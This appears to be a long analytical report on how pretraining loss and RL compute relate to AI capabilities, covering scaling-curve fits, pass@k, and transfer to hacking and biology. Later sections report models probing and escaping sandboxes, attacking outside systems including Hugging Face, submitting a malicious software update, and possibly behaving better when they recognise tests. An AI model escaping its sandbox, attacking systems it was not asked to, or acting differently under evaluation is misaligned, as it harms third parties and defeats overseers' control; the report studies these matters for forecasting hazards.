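The two companies' model losses can't be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the curves. Two of Anthropic's scores are close to outside figures from Epoch AI, which gives GPT-4o 128.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 on the public index.

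From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, shows what better pretraining alone could achieve at the time. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that ratio, o3's 0.002 drop in loss would account for less than one point, so almost all of its gain came from something other than lower loss. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

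This is close to the comparison that the hacking results lack, in which the base model stays the same and the later training changes. It still doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Reasoning models write far more tokens before they answer, and Ord found that most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advantage over its predecessor came with longer outputs. Developers also improve their data and fine-tuning between releases. The score rose by about 3 points from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet, even though 3.6 isn't a reasoning model.

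Pachocki had already conceded part of this. One weakness of perplexity he lists is that chain-of-thought reasoning brings a "drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering loss. He can still maintain that the abilities were latent in GPT-4o and that RL only brought them out in o1 and o3. Kaplan's table can't refute that, but it does show that loss alone would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do for a user in 2024 and 2025. This matters for judging hazard because a person planning an attack benefits from what a model actually does.

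Loss has also overpredicted capability gains. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, from 0.902 to 0.761. At the ratio of AECI points to loss implied by GPT-4.5, that fall alone should have added about 50 points, but GPT-6.2 Astra's AECI score is 176.4, only 27 points above o3's. METR found a similar mismatch in 2026. According to 机器之心, loss began to fall several times faster, but the ECI did not speed up as much. METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the gap. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

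### Doubts about the loss figures

Some of the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 may come from a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. thezvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for the switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 900, and two models predict the whole file equally well, with a total error of 900. The log-perplexity, which is the average error per token, is 0.90 with the old tokenizer and 1.00 with the new one, so the newer model looks worse although it is just as good. GPT-4o's base may therefore have improved on GPT-4's by more than the graph suggests. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would not be affected if all three use the same tokenizer.

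Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has proposed bits per byte as a remedy, which divides the total error by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. Microsoft also measured its base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, which Suleyman places in the same range as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two base models could test whether loss governs ability. If it does, they should reach similar skill after similar later training, even though different companies built them.

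Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement is harder to assess. thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI describes its held-out dataset as small. Anthropic's curve is some evidence that the change is real, because it comes from different data and also steepened in 2026. The three Sonnet models in Kaplan's table stayed at a loss of 0.279 until early 2025. Anthropic's loss then fell to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and to 0.225 with an internal model in November.

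The choice of dataset limits what can be inferred about hazards. OpenAI reported loss on its own code because it relies on that figure most, and Pachocki acknowledges that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted code was a poor guide to their general abilities. A model that predicts code better has probably learned more about software, which is relevant to hacking, but its improvement on code is much weaker evidence that it has learned more virology.

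Nobody knows how low loss can go, either. Some of the next token is always unpredictable, so

$$L = E + R,$$

where $E$ is the unknown floor and $R$ is the part that a better model could still remove. If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 cut the removable error from 0.31 to 0.16, and reaching 0.68 would halve it again. If the floor is 0.3, the first fall removed only a quarter of the removable error, and reaching 0.68 would remove about a sixth of the rest. Pachocki expects that progress in loss will appear to slow near the floor, while each small gain will correspond to a larger leap in ability. An equal distance on the graph could therefore mean very different things in 2023 and 2027.

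### What a limit on pretraining might encourage

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan thinks a limit on loss alone would push developers towards RL. They could take a smaller base model and apply RL to it very intensively, or move some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it wouldn't count towards the limit.

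A developer could also make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, and a model with a higher loss might perform just as well after RL. Kaplan considers a score such as the ECI harder to manipulate, because a company would have to release a worse product or lie about its results.

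He also suspects that heavy RL on a weak base is the more dangerous combination. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase points. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. The scores, where lower means less misaligned conduct, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (which has the strongest base).

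Four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

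Both companies have a commercial interest in which limits the industry adopts. But Anthropic has not treated pretraining as harmless. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If Pachocki is right that new capabilities come from pretraining, that delay will hold back new hazards more than the pauses in RL did earlier in the year.

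### Rare successes and new abilities

Researchers were arguing about elicitation long before these figures appeared. Their main tool is a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. Pass@k with a large $k$ comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce a correct solution at all. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, as an invented example with two problems shows.

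| | Base model, one attempt | After RL, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After RL, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 30% | 96% | 50% |

After RL, the model is ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve Problem B. This can happen because training strengthens the habits that solve Problem A. With a 1% pass rate on B, 16 attempts would usually produce no success for the training to reward.

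According to the summary in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Yue and colleagues found in April 2025 that base models matched or outperformed their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts. They concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers. Pachocki's account of elicitation is a broader version of the same idea.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion, arguing that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that RL led to sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failed completely on others. Another common reply to Yue is that short RL runs only have time to refine a model's existing habits, and that longer training would lead the model to solutions its base never finds.

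Pass@k can also mislead when $k$ is very large, because a model has many chances to guess the right answer. Every answer on the AIME mathematics exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Some of a base model's rare successes may be lucky guesses. These are much less likely in programming, where the whole solution has to work.

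For long tasks, the distinction between sharpening an ability and creating one matters much less in practice. An attack on a practice network might take 32 steps, all of which have to succeed. A base model that gets each step right 70% of the time would complete the whole attack about once in 90,000 attempts. If RL raised its reliability to 97% a step, it would succeed 38% of the time. No single step was new to the model, so in that sense RL only elicited what it could already do. But an attacker could use the model for this purpose only after the RL training.

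### An experiment with chess

Studying commercial models is a poor way to settle the dispute, because outsiders can't vary their pretraining and RL separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, published in July 2026, describes an experiment that varied both, using small language models that read and write only chess moves.

The researchers first trained models of between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned each model to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, which serves as a chain of thought. Finally, they used RL to train the models on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move in the solution and 0 if it made any mistake. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

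Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would play after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. When the total budget was small, cutting pretraining short to start RL early gave worse results, because the extra RL couldn't make up for the weaker base.

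In RL runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for pretraining often raised pass@16 more. These results agree with Yue and colleagues' findings and are some evidence against the idea that longer RL training is enough to produce new capabilities.

The researchers also examined individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, which goes beyond sharpening existing preferences, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The earlier model could still have made the nearly absent moves occasionally, so this finding doesn't show that RL produced moves the model was previously incapable of making.

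Chess makes for a clean experiment because a program can check every move, and the researchers controlled all of the pretraining data. But the experiment's small scale and narrow subject limit the conclusions. The main series of tests used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to pretrain a model, about 1/46,000 of what DeepSeek-V3 used. All of the pretraining data concerned chess, the same game used in RL, whereas most of a general model's pretraining data has nothing to do with hacking or biology. The researchers repeated part of the test on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to better results after RL and faster improvement during it, so the pattern isn't limited to chess.

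### How a better base model could make RL more productive

The chess results and Kaplan's table are compatible. Kaplan compares models with the same loss but different later training, while the chess law describes how performance changes with loss when the amount of RL is fixed. Together they suggest that performance depends on both pretraining and later training, and that improving either one increases the benefit of the other.

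The researchers fit the same kind of straight line as on the o1 chart, which approximates the early part of an S-shaped curve. More pretraining makes the line higher and steeper. As an invented example, suppose a weak base model starts at 30% and gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, while a strong one starts at 40% and gains 8. At 100 times the starting RL compute, the strong model reaches 56%. The weak model would need about 160,000 times the starting compute to match it.

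One plausible mechanism is that a better base model can learn from harder tasks. If better pretraining raises the pass rate on a task from 0.1% to 2%, the share of 128-attempt groups with at least one success rises from 12% to 92%. Tasks that rarely helped train the old model would then be useful for training the new one, which would also ease the shortage of suitable tasks.

Anthropic's 2026 models roughly fit this combined view. From Fable 5 to the internal model of November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an internal model from August scored lower than Opus 5.5 (175.8 against 177.4) despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243). The difference is small and may be noise, or Opus 5.5 may have had better training after pretraining.

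Ord's estimate of the returns from RL also seems less likely to hold for newer models. He measured the slope on charts for o1 and o3, whose base models had a loss of about 0.90. If OpenAI's newer base models are as much better as their loss suggests, and if the chess result holds for models tens of thousands of times larger, each tenfold increase in RL compute should now improve performance more than it did for o3. Without OpenAI's figures for RL compute, outsiders can't say how much more. Anthropic has given only a rough limit on its training compute. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less.

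## Whether performance curves from reinforcement learning can be extrapolated

Companies keep most of their RL compute figures secret, but researchers who run their own experiments know how much compute they used. They can record a model's score during training, fit a curve to part of the run and check whether it predicts the rest. If such forecasts held over large increases in compute, a developer could roughly predict the score from a run ten times larger before paying for it. Most published experiments use mathematics problems and models much smaller than commercial ones.

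### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They describe a model's pass rate after an amount $C$ of RL compute as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the pass rate climbs around that point. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid.

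As an invented example, suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

Someone who stopped at 100,000 GPU-hours would have seen two equal gains in a row, and might well expect a third.

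To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of their roughly 53,000 problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each held-back problem 16 times and recorded the average pass rate. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, out of the fit because scores rise quickly during that period and don't yet follow the curve. Then they tried many combinations of $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, found the best $B$ for each, and kept the combination whose curve was closest to the data.

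"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fits a performance curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and extends the curve to 100,000. The model's later scores stayed close to the prediction. The paper repeats the exercise with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, fitting up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave estimated performance ceilings within about 1.5 percentage points of one another, so the paper treats differences under 2 points as noise.

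These forecasts were easier than they sound because most of the improvement had already happened when they began. By the formula, with the published values for the longest run ($A$ = 64.5%, $B$ = 1.70 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,909 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000, so the forecast covered a rise of at most 3 percentage points. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began, which left a predicted rise of under 6 points. This is good evidence that researchers can project a curve that is already levelling off, but much weaker evidence that they could predict its ceiling from early in training.

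The predicted ceiling also depended heavily on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling was 100%. It fell to 74% when they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% with or without the earlier data, and the model leveled off near 65%.

### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

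Researchers can use the same method to test whether a change in training raises the performance ceiling or only helps the model reach it sooner. Several changes clearly raised the ceiling.

| Set-up | Fitted ceiling | Compute for half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 GPU-hours |
| Larger batches (2,048 rollouts per step, not 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 GPU-hours |
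| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens, not 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 GPU-hours |
| Larger model (Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 GPU-hours |

Larger batches and longer answers both make a run look worse at first. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made 79% of its total gain by 5,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run 21%. The large-batch run ends higher, so a developer who compared the two early on would have picked the wrong one.

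The formula that turns rewards into changes in the model also mattered, as did numerical precision. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The program that writes the rollouts and the program that updates the model had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and RL is very sensitive to such mismatches. Extrapolating the curve before this fix would have given the lower ceiling because of rounding.

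Khatri and colleagues found that other choices mainly affected speed. These include how the procedure averages the update over tokens and prompts, how it rescales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. But their results don't fully separate the choices that affect speed from those that affect the ceiling. Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling in one experiment, although their summary lists the choice of problems as affecting speed. When they removed single improvements from the finished recipe, including the precision repair, every version of the 8-billion-parameter model ended near the same ceiling.

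Some runs didn't follow a smooth curve for long. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit before they were finished. A curve fitted to the earlier, stable part of such a run doesn't predict the instability.

### A power law for seven sizes of model

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, chose a formula without a ceiling. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. With $L$ for the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that a model gets wrong, they found that

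$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the starting level and $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency. If $k$ were 0.1, an invented value, each tenfold increase in RL compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining errors. An error rate of 50% would fall to 40%, and then to 32%.

They tested the formula by using the early steps of a run to predict the rest of it, and by using models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Both predictions were close to the actual results. Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones is especially useful because a developer could do it before starting the expensive run.

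Larger models learned more from each unit of compute, but this advantage shrank with size. The researchers fitted it with

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N},$$

which approaches a maximum, $K_{\max}$, as models grow. Beyond 32 billion parameters there was little left to gain. The 32-billion model even beat the 72-billion one at first for the same compute, since each training step costs less with a smaller model.

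Under this formula, errors keep shrinking towards zero, but Khatri and colleagues saw a model level off with about a third of the problems unsolved. The Qwen2.5 experiments can't show which pattern holds for long runs, because they used at most on the order of 10²⁰ FLOP, several thousand times less than Epoch AI's estimate for the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1.

Tan and colleagues also found that, for a fixed total number of training examples, repeating a smaller set up to 25 times worked about as well as using examples without repetition. At 100 repetitions the model clearly overfitted, meaning that it got better at its training problems but worse at new ones. Moderate reuse could therefore make a limited supply of tasks last longer.

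### Two curves through the same points

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 coding problems in a second run. They fitted both curves to the results up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

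Up to step 200, the straight line and the sigmoid were often almost indistinguishable. On the 2024 AIME exam, the line accounted for 98.2% of the variation in the mathematics run's scores and the sigmoid for 98.1%. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems flattened, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on two mathematics tests and a planning test. A fairly small change in the training tasks therefore changed which curve predicted later scores better.

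The invented example above shows how this can happen. Its pass rates at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours lie exactly on a straight line, and between those points the sigmoid stays within about 2 percentage points of it, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. At 1,000,000 GPU-hours, however, the line predicts 73% and the sigmoid 60%, and by 100,000,000 the line exceeds 100%, which is impossible.

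The fitted ceilings were correspondingly unstable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model trained on both subjects had a ceiling of 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model had already scored 36.7% at step 200, so the first ceiling leaves room for a large further gain and the second leaves almost none. For the mathematics training run, the ceiling on the same test was 100%, with the halfway point so far beyond the data that Cheng and colleagues call it weakly identified.

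They also give a mathematical reason for the similarity. In their simplified model of RL, training raises the probability that the model picks a strategy that works. Over a narrow enough range of that probability, both formulas approximate the true path, and the possible error grows with the square of the range. Either curve should therefore fit a short stretch well, whatever happens later.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* makes the same practical point about its chess models. It used a straight line because researchers can't reliably identify a ceiling unless the run is long enough to reach it. Ord's slopes from company charts are also straight lines, as is the trend that, according to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in 2026 for the training scores of its commercial model Muse Spark. These lines describe the gains so far, but they are not evidence that the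 gains will continue at the same rate over another hundredfold increase in compute. A sigmoid fitted to the same data wouldn't be good evidence that the gains will stop, either.

### Transfer and coverage outside the training set

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems held out from the training collection. Scores on other tests usually rose too, but in the small-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while scores on the held-out problems kept improving. In those runs, a forecast based on the held-out problems would have been accurate for those problems but misleading about mathematics in general.

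The gap is wider between subjects. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same mathematics training, then tested both on other work.

| Test | Qwen, before and after RL | Gemma, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
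| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ToolUse (operating software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |

Both models improved at mathematics, but on planning, science and tool use, one improved and the other got worse. The training data and the mathematics curve would not have been enough to predict whether a given model would improve on those tasks. Tan and colleagues found very little transfer from mathematics to programming or science, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

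In the extension to step 350, Cheng and colleagues' curves predicted mathematics scores consistently, but the team called its predictions for coding and planning "brittle". Averages over several tests were steadier than any single test. This is a problem for forecasting hazards, where a particular skill matters more than the average.

Cheng and colleagues also measured coverage, meaning pass@k with a large $k$. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but its success rate within 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%, a loss of only two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, both rates rose, from 4% to 10% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. With coding problems added to the training, the rate within 1,024 attempts reached 67%.

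So RL can widen coverage as well as narrow it, and the largest gains came where the base model had seldom succeeded. This is some evidence against the view that RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. The researchers are more cautious, suggesting that RL may have made a very rare strategy common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts, without creating anything new.

Another language model sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by method, using 16 answers per question from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Sixteen answers is a small sample, so the base model may have been able to use many of those methods occasionally.

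### Forecasts for agents

Khatri and colleagues left agentic tasks to future work. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves for such tasks, including software repair, web browsing and operating apps, and found that total compute alone predicts performance poorly. Two runs of the same model with equal compute ended 14 percentage points apart because training was divided differently between environments, tasks and repeated attempts.

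The researchers therefore gave each ingredient its own curve. If $D$ is the amount of one ingredient and the others are plentiful, then

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate and $L_\infty$ is the part that more of this ingredient can't remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts, in an experiment on mathematics with a programming tool. Doubling the number of environments thus removes about 25% of the removable loss. Doubling the tasks removes 16%, and doubling the attempts only 7%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and kind of work that they tried.

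Much of the benefit came from real variety in the training environments. In software repair, He and colleagues compared training on 64 variants of one code repository with training on eight variants of each of eight repositories, at the same compute. The success rate on unseen repositories was 18.0% with one training repository and 26.1% with eight. This supports the laboratories' strategy of training on many different environments, at least for skills as closely related as repairing different programs.

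Using only models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and their four smallest budgets, they also predicted that a 14-billion-parameter model would score 51.7% with four times the largest of those budgets. It scored 51.3%. When most of the same budget went to repeated attempts, it scored 42.9%.

That is a harder test than projecting the end of a flattening curve, since both the model and the budget were new. But the forecast concerned mathematics problems with a Python tool, the setting in the experiment least like a real workplace. The run used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL. He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is robust, not their exact values, and they leave verification at the scale of the most advanced models to future work.

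### A hundredfold forecast in two video games

The longest successful extrapolation comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their curves predicted performance at up to 100 times more compute, but only after they changed how they scored it.

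The average game score didn't extrapolate, because the points a game awards don't rise smoothly as a network learns. The researchers instead used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every network played the same fixed set of levels, and in each pair of networks, the one with the higher score on a level counted as its winner. The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, gaining 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a network would then beat one trained with a tenth of the compute on about four levels in five.

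*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents on open-ended tasks, where raw scores may not mean the same thing at different scales. It compares an agent that works for longer with one that starts again many times. If one set of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, it will contain the better result 10 times out of 11, which equals a lead of exactly 400 Elo points. An agent whose rating rises by less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute therefore gains less from working longer than it would from starting again.

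A relative rating is a limited measure of danger because it can show that the next model will usually beat the last one without showing whether the next model can complete a particular attack. Even in the games, the smooth trend hid irregularities. In Craftax, the best network size didn't always grow with compute, which Zheng and colleagues connect to a known problem in RL where learning one part of a task interferes with learning another. They therefore argue that scaling laws needn't exist for every RL environment.

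### From a fitted curve to a hazardous skill

Each of these curves is specific to a training recipe, set of tasks and scoring rule, and most are also specific to one base model. A better base model makes the line steeper, as the chess experiment found. A curve's "ceiling" is therefore the limit of one training setup, and the same model may score higher with different training. Cheng and colleagues' sigmoid put Qwen's ceiling on AIME 2024 at 36% with mathematics training and 47% with coding problems added. The same base model scored 63% after it learned from worked solutions written by a larger model.

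The test can also impose a ceiling, since no model can score above 100%. Every pass-rate curve must therefore flatten eventually, even if the underlying skill is still improving. Conversely, a rising score on mathematics problems doesn't show that the model is getting better at anything else, as Gemma's results in planning and science make clear.

None of these experiments tested hacking or practical laboratory work. Their curves can't forecast a score on AISI's practice networks, however well they fit, because nobody measured how performance on such networks changes as RL compute grows. A developer could measure this by saving perhaps eight versions of a model during one RL run and testing each on the same network with the same token limit. Those scores would support a forecast of hacking skill, but only for that base model and that mixture of training tasks.

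The nearest public equivalent is AISI's pair of results for Claude Mythos Preview, and any of the formulas above would pass through two points.

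## Whether the gains carry over to hacking, biology and other hazardous work

Anyone who uses RL curves for mathematics to forecast hacking or biology capabilities is assuming that the skill carries over. That assumption is more reasonable for some dangerous work than for other kinds. RL suits tasks where a program can check success and a model can make thousands of attempts quickly. If developers can't or don't train on the dangerous task itself, any gains on it depend on how closely their ordinary training resembles it.

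| Kind of work | Can a program check success? | Time for one attempt | Closest ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Yes, on a practice network | Minutes to many hours | Software work |
| Finding weaknesses in encryption | Often, by testing an attack or checking a proof | Minutes to many hours | Mathematics |
| Answering biology questions | Yes, if the answer is known | Minutes | Science questions |
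| Biology at the laboratory bench | Only after an experiment | Days to weeks | Very little |
| AI research | Partly, for example by measuring a model's speed or score | Minutes to weeks | Software work |

### AISI's trend for hacking tasks

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each challenge in a large set of narrow hacking challenges. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

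In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

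By a rough calculation, if task length had doubled every 4.7 months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Each of these tasks takes experts at least 8 hours.

Those results also show that the test had become too easy to measure the newest models well. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell where their reliability would start to fall. Without the token cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, and on especially few of the longest ones, and used experts' estimates for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust, since leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between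 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software work, which is close to its own figure for hacking. The rates would be similar if hacking skill grew out of general coding skill, but this doesn't show that RL was responsible, because better base models would probably improve both kinds of work. AISI plots task length against the date rather than RL compute, so its trend can't show what would happen if developers did twice as much RL or stopped doing it.

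### Whether developers trained their models to hack

Anthropic and OpenAI have given different accounts of where their models' hacking ability came from. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI said in its February announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex that this was the first model it had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities.

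If models learn to hack from ordinary coding practice, a developer can't avoid the danger by leaving hacking tasks out of training, and general agentic RL predicts hacking ability fairly well. If they need direct training in hacking, forecasts have to account for which tasks each developer chooses. Anthropic's account supports the first possibility, while OpenAI's is compatible with both, because direct training may have added to a skill that was growing anyway.

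In *What I learned this week*, a set of notes he warns are very rough, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that coding skill may carry over to hacking because, to a language model, fixing your own software looks the same as finding bugs in someone else's. People use coding models for such repairs all the time, and developers train the models heavily for this work. His point applies best to finding a flaw, since a full attack also requires planning and recovering from errors, which agentic RL trains.

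AISI's results fit this explanation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both far above the earlier trend, even though Anthropic said it hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, while OpenAI had trained at least one earlier model for some aspects of hacking. A proper test would give two copies of the same base model equal amounts of RL but include security tasks for only one. Neither company has published such a comparison.

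Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, published in August 2026, raises the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic unintentionally trained their models to become better hackers. It reports that in May, OpenAI gave a model a spreadsheet training task involving online files that the model's isolated environment blocked. The model began to probe the environment's defences, and over the following weeks other models found ways past them. OpenAI's staff noticed only after the models had crashed a server, around the start of July.

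A blocked task could teach hacking through the ordinary arithmetic of RL. If the permitted route doesn't work, every attempt that follows the rules fails. Suppose that one attempt in 16 gets around the block and finishes the task. Its advantage is

$$1 - \frac{1}{16} \approx +0.94,$$

the largest that any attempt in a group of 16 can have, and training makes each of its steps more probable. The incident doesn't show that breaking out earned the models a reward, so the accidental training remains a plausible suspicion. If it did happen, an inventory of a developer's hacking environments would miss it, since nobody would list a spreadsheet task as hacking practice.

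The same article describes models attacking real targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Attacks on real targets are better evidence of usable skill than results on any practice network. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three past incidents in which Claude models attacked other organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar attack by one of its models. In an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to a real software project, whose owner spotted and rejected it.

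These cases make it harder to argue that the rising scores are only an artefact of the tests. But they don't give a success rate, because the number of failed attempts is unknown. In many of the cases, the models were also running without their usual safeguards.

### The cryptography announcements of late 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, should also suit RL, because a program can test an attack on a small version of an encryption scheme or check a formal proof. Mathematics is already a standard subject for RL. But an unsolved problem has a pass rate close to 0%, so a model can't learn much by attempting it repeatedly. It has to learn from solvable problems and apply what it learns to unsolved ones.

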